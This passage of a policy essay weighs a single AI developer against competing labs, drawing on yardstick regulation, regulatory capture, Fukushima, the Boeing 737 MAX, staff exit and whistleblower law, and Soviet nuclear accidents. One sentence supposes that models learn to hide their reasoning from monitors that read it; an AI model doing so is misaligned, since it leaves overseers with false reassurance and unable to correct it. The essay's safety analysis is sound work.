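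Courts offer another way to examine a developer. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents, Axios reports. The same powers could apply to a private monopolist. A state-owned developer would be harder to sue, because governments can often claim immunity or withhold evidence as secret.

### A regulator with nothing to compare

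Even a regulator with full legal powers has trouble deciding what to demand. The developer knows how much a precaution would cost and how well it would work, and it has a reason to exaggerate the cost. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed that regulators solve this problem for local monopolies, such as electricity and water companies, by setting each company's price according to the costs of the others.

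In the model, company *i* can reduce its cost per unit to c_i by spending R(c_i) on improvements. The regulator sets its price, p_i, at the average unit cost of the other companies, and gives it a payment, T_i, equal to their average spending on improvements. If customers buy q(p_i) units at that price, the company's profit is:

(p_i − c_i) × q(p_i) − R(c_i) + T_i

The company cannot affect p_i or T_i, because both depend only on what the others do. It therefore keeps cutting costs until another dollar spent on improvements would save exactly one dollar, which means −R′(c_i) = q(p_i). If the companies are identical, they all reach the same cost, charge a price equal to it, and spend the amount on improvements that is best for society. If two companies had unit costs of $50 and $52 and a third had a unit cost of $60, the third could charge only $51 and would lose $9 on every unit.

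With only one company, the regulator has no average of other companies' costs to use in setting the price. If it bases the price on the company's own costs, the company has little reason to reduce them.

A safety regulator can compare precautions in the same way. If a developer said it could not afford to monitor its agents as closely as OpenAI now does, the regulator could point out that OpenAI pays for it. Anthropic notified the victims of its first three break-ins three days after finding them, while OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had many more incidents to sort through. But without it, the Australian government would have had little except OpenAI's word on how long an investigation takes.

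The Cyber Safety Review Board made this kind of comparison when it judged Microsoft's security against that of other cloud companies.

Shleifer's basic model covers only costs, which a company could cut by being careless. Tangerås (2002), in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*, considers a regulator that also receives some information about quality, and finds that comparing companies can improve both their efficiency and the quality of what they provide. For AI, this would require measures of safety that developers could not easily manipulate, and researchers are still working out what those would be.

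The companies could also agree to mislead the regulator. If they all said that a safeguard was impossible, the regulator would have no counterexample to cite. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two companies that face this temptation repeatedly, and finds that collusion is harder to maintain when the regulator rewards the one that tells the truth. Comparing companies also doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make. If all the developers rely on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and models learn to hide that reasoning, the developers' results may all look equally reassuring.

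British law requires the competition authority to consider whether a merger between two large water companies in England or Wales would make it harder for the water regulator to compare the remaining companies. In 1996 the government blocked two bids for South West Water partly for this reason. The companies did not compete for household customers, so an ordinary antitrust review might have found little wrong.

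A government could still make some comparisons within a single AI project by giving several laboratories separate managers, budgets and safety teams. It could also compare the project with foreign developers, though they might not share much. But laboratories with the same owner can agree on what to say more easily than rivals can, and the owner could discipline any laboratory that embarrassed the others.

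### Why regulators side with companies

A regulator may have all the information it needs and still fail to act. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries often want regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A law can keep out newcomers or weaken competing products, and the companies that gain will offer politicians votes and money in return.

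Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks competed with them on short trips, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks and where the railroads' average journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to them. The political strength of each side helped to explain the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the view that states were only protecting their roads.

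In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why some groups organize more easily than others. When lobbyists defeat a costly rule, every company in the industry benefits, including those that didn't pay for the lobbying, so each would prefer that the others pay. If a rule would cost an industry $20 million and fighting it would cost $10 million, a monopolist would fight. Five equal companies would lose only $4 million each, so none would pay for the campaign alone.

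The difference shrinks when the companies are very large. A rule that cost the AI industry $5 billion would cost each of five equal developers $1 billion, and any of them would gladly spend $50 million to stop it. Olson emphasized that small groups can often organize. His theory explains why five developers have more influence than millions of their customers, but gives much less reason to expect one developer to have more influence than five.

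Rivals can also lobby together, as the leading developers did in 2026 when they sought the antitrust exemption that critics called "moat-digging." But they often want different things. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, while Anthropic's chief executive told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers had heard from a frontier developer that such rules were workable. A monopolist that disliked the bill could have told them the rules were unworkable, and no one with similar experience would have been there to contradict it.

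Staffing is also a problem. To supervise frontier training, an agency needs people who have done it. If there were only one developer, nearly all of them would have worked there, and many would hope to return. An official who angers Google can still look for a job at Anthropic, but one who angered a sole developer might have to leave the field.

Supporters of a single developer can reply that one company is simpler to supervise. An agency with 50 specialists could put all of them in one company instead of ten in each of five. The specialists would have only one set of systems to learn, and the company could not excuse a shortcut by pointing to a less careful competitor. This is an advantage if the agency is independent and has enough money, but if the company has captured the agency, its inspections may only give the public false reassurance.

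### TEPCO and the power companies

The tsunami that struck Japan on March 11, 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company, or TEPCO, which then had a monopoly on selling electricity to households in and around Tokyo. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the accident was the result of "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO."

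The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The main safety agency, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk but did not order it to act. In the early 1990s another body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked the power companies to write the justification for not planning for a long blackout.

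An earlier scandal had shown that the authorities were reluctant to confront TEPCO. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for General Electric, one of its suppliers, told the government that TEPCO had falsified safety records. Officials gave TEPCO his name and took two years to make the case public.

But TEPCO was one of nine regional power companies that ran nuclear plants in Japan. Most of them had monopolies over households in their own areas, so regulators could compare them as Shleifer recommended. At Onagawa, closer to the earthquake than TEPCO's plant, Tohoku Electric had built its reactors nearly 15 meters above the sea. The tsunami there reached about 13 meters, and the plant shut down safely. TEPCO's main buildings stood at about 10 meters. Its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, but the company gave that figure to the safety agency only four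 days before the disaster.

The power companies also lobbied together. The commission described how TEPCO used the companies' trade federation to resist new safety rules and draw out negotiations with the regulators. Tohoku Electric had little to gain by telling the public that its plant was better protected, because it could not take TEPCO's household customers.

Fukushima is therefore strong evidence that regulators can fail to control companies that face little competition, but it does not show that one company captures a regulator more easily than several do. It does suggest that having several companies to compare does not help if the regulator does not want to compare them. Several laboratories inside one AI project might resemble the Japanese power companies, in that a regulator could compare their different practices but the laboratories would have no reason to expose one another.

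### Boeing and the FAA

Boeing has been the only American maker of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Two of its 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that Boeing had added repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. The US House transportation committee published the results of its inquiry in September 2020.

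The committee blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airplanes. The law allowed the FAA to delegate much of its checking to Boeing employees, and the committee found that some of them knew of safety problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

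After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash happened about three months after that analysis.

People who fear complacent monopolists and people who fear races can both cite this case. Boeing had no domestic competitor that might have shown the FAA a better design, and the government had strong reasons to protect its only large manufacturer. But Boeing was also racing its European rival Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of the A320 in December 2010. By the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order it, and Boeing responded with the MAX. The committee found that pressure to keep up with Airbus had led Boeing to hold down costs,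 protect its schedule, and avoid changes that would have required pilots to train in simulators.

Airbus offered airlines an alternative, but it could not inspect the MAX's software and did not expose the fault. It overtook Boeing as the largest maker of airliners in 2019, after the crashes. In this case, competition encouraged Boeing to rush the design and penalized it only after people had died.

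Foreign regulators provided a better check. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union and many other countries followed before the FAA grounded it on March 13. European officials then insisted on reviewing Boeing's changes themselves, which they could do because Boeing needed their permission to fly its airplanes in Europe.

A national AI monopolist would be in much the same position as Boeing. It would be the only domestic supplier of a technology its government badly wanted, and it would still have a rival abroad, probably less than a year behind. If it sold its models in other countries, regulators there could block a dangerous one. But they could not block models that it used only internally or supplied only to its own government.

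## What staff who disagree can do

If a monopolist used a dangerous model only internally, its employees might be the only people able to warn anyone. The economist Albert Hirschman described the choices of people who dislike what their organization is doing in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. They can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people in the organization longer than their own interest would, which gives their objections more time to work.

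### One employer for a rare skill

Hirschman thought that people who can easily leave are less likely to object, but that their objections carry more weight. A manager who ignores a valued engineer may lose her to a competitor. The threat of leaving works only if the manager believes it, which depends on how much the engineer would lose by going.

Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year at a frontier developer. A rival would pay her $900,000, and the best job outside frontier AI would pay $250,000. If objecting to a launch carries a 20 percent chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $20,000 a year with a rival and $150,000 without one. Her threat to resign is also less believable without a rival, because resigning would then cost her $750,000 a year.

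Foreign staff have even more to lose. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or change visas. If only one company wanted her skills and it dismissed her, she could lose her right to stay in the country as well as her career.

In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had generally assumed voice (speaking up) takes time, effort and sometimes money, while exit (leaving) takes none of these. That assumption fits a customer changing brands better than a specialist leaving a monopolist. He added that voice can also be a benefit, since some people find it rewarding to fight for a cause. A few employees would therefore object whatever the consequences for them, but a safety system that relies on them is fragile.

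A single employer's power over its staff also has limits. Without competitors bidding for its engineers, it might pay them much less, so they would give up less by leaving. For example, an engineer paid $400,000 who could earn $250,000 in another industry would lose only $150,000 a year. The employer would also have no rivals to hire replacements from, so it could not easily continue if half its specialists refused to work on a dangerous model. But the staff's leverage would shrink as AI systems took over more of the research.

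Staff cannot always move between employers, even when there are several. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies of agreeing not to approach one another's staff, and the companies settled. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year. California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, which is one reason its AI researchers change employers freely.

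### When the critics go

Hirschman also saw that easy exit can protect a bad organization. He noticed that Nigeria's state railway performed badly even though trucks competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. Because the government covered its losses, the railway hardly suffered when they left. He made a similar point about Latin American rulers who encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

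Opposition among a laboratory's safety staff can shrink because critics leave faster than their colleagues. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers would resist a risky launch, and that 30 percent of those critics leave each year but only 5 percent of the others do. After three years without hiring, about 7 critics would remain among 75 researchers. Their share would have fallen from 20 percent to 9 percent, even if no one had changed their mind.

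OpenAI has lost many such people. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic later that month. In August a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left. These departures fit Hirschman's account, but they do not prove that the critics would have changed OpenAI's decisions by staying. Leike said he had already been disagreeing with the company's leaders for quite some time before he resigned.

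Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several former colleagues. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* describes the founders as people who wanted to build AI more carefully. Starting a company let them try their own methods and later gave Leike another lab to join. Anthropic has since tested OpenAI's models and publicly disagreed with it over regulation.

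It also became another competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 33 percent to 50 percent when each team knows only its own capability, µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum. The model treats every team as equally willing to cut corners, so it may exaggerate the danger from a newcomer that cares more about safety. Still, any rival laboratory that Amodei's group set up would have added to the race in some way. Under a monopoly, they would have had to stay and argue or give up frontier research, and nobody can know whether they would have won the argument.

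Unlike someone who leaves a railway, a former employee of an AI developer still has to live with whatever it builds. Hirschman thought that people in organizations whose products affect everybody had good reason to stay and fight, or to leave and keep criticizing from outside.

He also warned that this reasoning can keep people in a bad organization for too long. The more harm the organization might do, the more its members can persuade themselves that they must stay to prevent the worst. A safety researcher who thinks her employer may cause a catastrophe could use this argument to justify staying through almost anything. The argument would be more tempting under a monopoly, because there would be no other frontier laboratory where she might do some good.

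### The staff against the board

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how strong a collective threat to leave can be. The nonprofit board that controlled the company could dismiss its chief executive, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

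The employees could threaten to move to Microsoft because it had the money, the computers and a license to much of OpenAI's technology. They would have given up far less by moving there than by leaving the field. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered an upcoming sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Their letter is therefore weak evidence of what they thought about safety.

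If OpenAI had been the only organization allowed to train frontier models in 2023, its staff would have had nowhere comparable to go, and the board's dismissal of Sam Altman would probably have stood. This is a serious point in favor of a single developer, because a careful board could overrule a reckless chief executive without fearing that he would take the staff and start again elsewhere. But the same lack of alternatives would make it just as easy for a reckless board to dismiss a careful chief executive.

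It is also unclear how much this dispute concerned safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even if the old board was wrong about him, its legal power to dismiss him meant little when nearly all the staff could leave together.

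### Warnings from people without a new job

OpenAI's critics have also spoken out without moving to a competitor. When Kokotajlo resigned in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and departing employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. He refused, although his shares were worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox reported on the terms that May, OpenAI promised not to enforce them, and he kept the shares.

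Such a clause makes exit less useful as a warning, because it stops people who leave from explaining why. Competition did not prevent OpenAI from using one, and Anthropic later admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms. But a monopolist would have less reason to worry that such terms would put off recruits.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that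 worried the signers didn't involve any violation.

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, although they could presumably have found jobs at rival companies. Some of an employee's fears, such as being sued or gaining a reputation for disloyalty, do not depend on how many employers there are.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders have almost no way to tell whether this was retaliation, which may be enough to discourage other employees from speaking up.

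Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." His post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and The Indian Express linked it to growing public alarm about AI.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. But he had worked there for only four months, and he held shares in OpenAI, so he had some wealth to fall back on. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what would happen as the pressure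 grew. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*.

Competition between developers lets staff who disagree with one move to another. Coxon had already done this when he left OpenAI for a company with a better reputation for safety, but that didn't help, because he objected to the race between the companies. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions," according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and suggested an agreement between rivals to slow down or a temporary ban on some advances. Someone with this objection gains little from having a third or fourth developer to join.

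In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Few companies would welcome such a statement from a senior employee. Hubinger may have found it easier to speak because he could have found work at a competitor if Anthropic had dismissed him. Anthropic also had a reason to tolerate the statement, because it recruits people partly by being candid about danger.

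Signing the 2026 letter about a slowdown took less courage because more than 1,300 AI company employees signed it, and no company could dismiss so many researchers without damaging itself. Some of their employers' leaders also favored slowing down, so the letter is not good evidence that staff could safely sign something their managers strongly opposed.

| What staff did | Whether it needed a rival | What else it needed |
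|---|---|---|
| Left OpenAI to found Anthropic, 2021 | It needed the freedom to create one | Investors |
| Threatened to join Microsoft, 2023 | Yes, or a company able to become one | Nearly all the staff |
| Left OpenAI for Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | A matching vacancy |
| Refused OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | No | Willingness to lose money, and press coverage |
| Signed *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | No | A public audience, and anonymity for some |
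| Resigned from Anthropic, 2026 | No | Savings and a public audience |
| Signed the letter on a slowdown, 2026 | Not directly | Many other signers |

The public warnings could therefore have happened under a private monopoly, though fewer people might have given them. Savings matter a great deal to staff deciding whether to leave, and NDTV notes that most of those who left earlier had stayed for years and cashed out their shares. A state-owned developer might pay ordinary government salaries and offer no shares. It could also classify its research, which would make some public warnings a crime. Soviet officials suppressed warnings from reactor engineers, who had no other reactor industry to join.

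The actions that required a rival developer either moved skilled people and their knowledge out of the organization they distrusted or forced it to give in within days. A warning works more slowly, because someone with power has to hear it and decide to act.

### What the law protects

If a monopoly left staff with no other developer to work for, a law could at least make it safer for them to object. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

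These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he might not have qualified, even though the people who train a model may be the first to see that something is wrong. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The new protections also do not cover posts on X or newspaper interviews. Older California law covers all employees, but mainly when they report something illegal.

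The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. This would close much of the gap that *A Right to Warn* describes, because the danger would not have to be illegal.

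Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly in late September 2026 by asking for every senator's consent, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic leaders have not yet decided how to handle AI.

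States have had trouble passing their own protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told a senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill also required safety plans and incident reports, and the White House objected to the bill as a whole, so its opinion of the whistleblower clause alone is unknown.

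In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of EU law, leaves out much of national security, and would be hard to enforce if an American company dismissed a researcher in California.

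Winning a retaliation case would also be worth less under a monopoly. A court might order the developer to take the researcher back, but she would return to managers she had accused and have no other developer to move to. Money would help her more than reinstatement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. An engineer who lost $750,000 a year for 20 years would lose $15 million, which is 10 percent of a $150 million fine. SB 53 provides no such awards and caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent award would cover less than five months of her loss.

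A government that owned the developer might be reluctant to fine it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but not employees of the intelligence agencies, so it would not protect the staff of a national AI project inside one of those agencies. Even for the civil servants it covers, the board that hears their appeals could not decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 because it had too few members.

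### Other places to object from

Staff also need to be able to report concerns to someone who can understand them, so a regulator could run a confidential channel staffed by specialists. But a regulator loyal to the developer might reveal who made a report, as Japanese officials did when they gave TEPCO the name of an inspector who had reported problems there. Staff would be safer reporting to a regulator outside the ministry that owned or promoted the developer. In a small team, managers might still guess who had reported a fault if only three or four people knew about it.

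A monopolist could also offer some safety researchers tenure, which universities give professors so that they can hold unpopular opinions without losing their jobs. It could then dismiss those researchers only for serious misconduct, so they would no longer need a rival's job offer to object safely. But their managers could still deny them computers, move them to a dull project or stop inviting them to meetings. Tenure would also protect researchers who had stopped working hard.

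Managers might also get used to tenured critics. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration. Their colleagues treated each doubter as an official critic, whose objections everyone expected and nobody had to answer. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A tenured critic needs some power as well as a salary, such as the right to delay a launch until an outside panel has heard the objection. Even formal reviews may not be enough, since NASA managers overruled engineers who objected to launches.

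People could leave the monopolist for universities or testing bodies and still work on AI. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR, which now examines OpenAI's systems. Such moves give outsiders an experienced critic without adding a competitor, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants a single developer.

These jobs would make a threat to leave believable only if there were enough of them and they paid well enough. If a testing institute paid the engineer in the earlier example $700,000, dismissal would cost her $300,000 a year instead of $750,000. Even with money from a tax on the monopolist, the institute could hire only a small share of the developer's staff. It might need evaluators but not experts in running huge training runs.

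Former employees would also lose touch with the newest models. Someone who left two years ago may know how the company tested its systems then, but not whether it still tests them that way. Regular access to the laboratory would help, provided the monopolist had no right to turn away people who left after a quarrel.

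## The safety record of the Soviet nuclear monopoly

The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected every reactor in the country until it collapsed in 1991. Engineers who thought a reactor was dangerous had no independent newspaper or court to turn to. The state's specialists knew about serious faults in Chernobyl-type reactors years before one exploded. The program therefore comes close to a test, which AI lacks, of what a developer with no domestic rival does when it finds a fault that the public doesn't know about.

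### Designers, operators and inspectors

The Soviet atomic project began in earnest in 1945 under Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, and aimed to match the American bomb. In 1953 the government put the nuclear industry under a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a name chosen to hide its work. The ministry mined uranium, made plutonium, built warheads and ran its own closed cities. Efim Slavsky headed it from 1957 to 1986.

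Nuclear power stations involved a second ministry. In 1991 a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg described how the two ministries divided the work. Its report is translated in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a study by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl and so had some reason to defend its staff, but his commission listed violations by both the staff and the designers.

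The Kurchatov Institute, a leading center for nuclear physics, was the scientific manager of the Chernobyl reactors, and the design bureau NIKIET was their chief designer. Both worked under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also supplied the fuel. The Ministry of Power, which ran ordinary coal and hydroelectric stations, built and operated Chernobyl. *Producing Power* (2015), by the historian Sonja Schmid, describes an industry that grew out of both weapons work and electrification, and whose experts had different ideas about how to make a reactor safe.

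Planners compared three designs for Chernobyl in 1967. The RBMK, in which water flows through nearly 1,700 tubes in a block of graphite, ranked worst on engineering and cost, but it was the furthest developed and its equipment was the easiest to get. The two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968, then switched to the RBMK nine months later. A monopoly can evidently consider several approaches, but in this case a shortage of equipment determined the choice.

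The country also had written safety rules, and designers had to list every way a plant departed from them. Nobody made such a list for Chernobyl's fourth reactor, although Shteynberg's commission found that the reactor violated nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. Three state bodies approved the safety report in 1975 anyway. One of them, the nuclear safety inspectorate, was until 1984 a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose work it regulated.

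### Mayak

The Mayak plant in the southern Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. In early 1949, tubes in its first reactor corroded so badly that the reactor had to stop. Uranium was scarce, so managers had workers pull out tens of thousands of irradiated fuel pieces, largely by hand, and put the usable ones back. The reactor restarted after about two months, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb that August.

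Separating plutonium from used fuel produces large amounts of radioactive liquid. Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak poured about 76 million cubic meters of it into the Techa River. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) puts the radioactivity released at about 100 petabecquerels (10^17 atomic decays a second). About 95 percent of that radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river, and many drank from it.

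The plant discovered in 1951 how badly it had contaminated the river. It began sending most of the waste to a small lake instead, and officials told villagers to stop using the river without explaining why. The state took most of a decade to move about 7,500 people. The residents of Metlino, seven kilometers downstream, stayed until 1956. A large resettlement program for Muslyumovo, farther down the river, began only in 2006.

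In 2005 Lyudmila Krestinina and colleagues published a study of nearly 30,000 people who had lived beside the Techa. They estimated that radiation caused about 2.5 percent of the group's 1,842 solid cancer deaths, or roughly 46, and more than half of its leukemia deaths.

Mayak kept its most radioactive waste in underground tanks that needed constant cooling. The cooling failed in one tank, and so did the instruments that should have alerted the staff. The liquid evaporated, and on September 29, 1957, the dry salts exploded. The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Roughly 90% fell near the tank, and the wind carried the rest northeast over a strip about 300 kilometers long.

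Within ten days, the authorities moved about 1,100 people from the nearest villages. They later moved another 9,600, who had by then lived on contaminated land for between eight months and nearly two years. A week after the explosion, a newspaper in Chelyabinsk, the regional capital, described a strange glow in the sky as the northern lights.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. The next year, the CIA released documents showing that it had received reports of an accident long before but had not made them public. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in 1989, 32 years after it happened.

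Medvedev's case supports Hirschman's point that people who leave can keep criticizing from outside. It also suggests that a foreign rival may not expose a monopolist's accidents even when it knows about them. Critics suspected that the CIA had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry.

The weapons program was a monopoly at home but was racing the United States, so Mayak's record cannot show whether the monopoly or the race made it dangerous. The dates suggest that the race explains a good deal. The hand-sorting of fuel and the worst dumping came within about three years of the first bomb test, when the Soviet Union was furthest behind. The race is a weaker explanation for a waste tank that was still unrepaired eight years after that test. It hardly explains the long silence, because the secrecy hid more from Soviet villagers than from American intelligence.

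Kate Brown's history *Plutopia* (2013) provides evidence that dictatorship alone was not to blame for the contamination around Mayak. It compares Mayak's closed city with the town beside Hanford, the American plutonium plant, and finds that both plants contaminated their surroundings on a vast scale. But Hanford was also part of a state monopoly in an arms race, so this comparison does not separate the effects of monopoly from those of racing either.

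### How a shutdown could raise the power

The RBMK's most notorious fault was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow the chain reaction. If nearly all of them started from their highest position, lowering them could briefly speed it up:

1. Water cools the fuel, but it also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Graphite absorbs far fewer.
2. Each rod had a long section that absorbed neutrons, with a section of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the space that the absorber left when an operator raised the rod.
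3. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core, with 1.25 meters of water above it and 1.25 meters below.
4. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. That part of the core now absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction there sped up while the absorber was still entering at the top.
5. The rods moved at about 0.4 meters a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to fill the gap.
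6. The extra heat turned more water into steam. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in this reactor the power rose further.

Rods that were already partly lowered began absorbing neutrons as soon as they moved, which normally outweighed the effect. Shteynberg's commission cites calculations that an emergency shutdown would slow the reaction strongly if the rods already in the core were equivalent to about 30 fully inserted ones. With the equivalent of 15, it would do little for the first six seconds, and with seven it would speed up the reaction for eight seconds.

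The first draft of the design, from 1965, had absorbers seven meters long, enough to cover the whole core, but in the final version they were five meters or less. The number of rods reserved for emergencies fell from 68 to 21, and later rose to 24. All the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The designers wrote that abrupt shutdowns were unacceptable where one station supplied a large share of a grid's electricity, so they built a system that usually lowered the reactor's power gradually. The commission concluded that they had judged the emergency system by how well it kept the plant supplying electricity rather than how well it protected the reactor.

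### Ten years of warnings

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one tube. But in 1976 specialists from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building's own commission called for studies of how steam affected the reaction, and the Kurchatov Institute said the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system. The industry did not install one until after Chernobyl.

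The Ukrainian historian Yusov (2024) writes in *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля* that Mikhail Karrask, the engineer at the controls, played a key role in the Leningrad accident. Shteynberg's commission blames the reactor's design. Both may be right, because an operator's mistake can do far more damage in an unstable reactor.

Part of the lesson did reach other plants. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the rules gained two limits after Leningrad. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to keep the reactor running with the equivalent of fewer than 26 rods in the core, and had to shut it down below 15. He said staff at Chernobyl thought the limits were there to help them spread power evenly through the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency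 shutdown might not work with too few rods in. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and had a strong motive to say this, but Shteynberg's commission and the IAEA's advisers agree with him.

In a 1980 study, NIKIET listed several of the reactor's dangerous properties, including that it was less stable with fewer rods in the core and that its power could become very uneven when it was running at a low level. In 1982 fuel failed in Chernobyl's first reactor.

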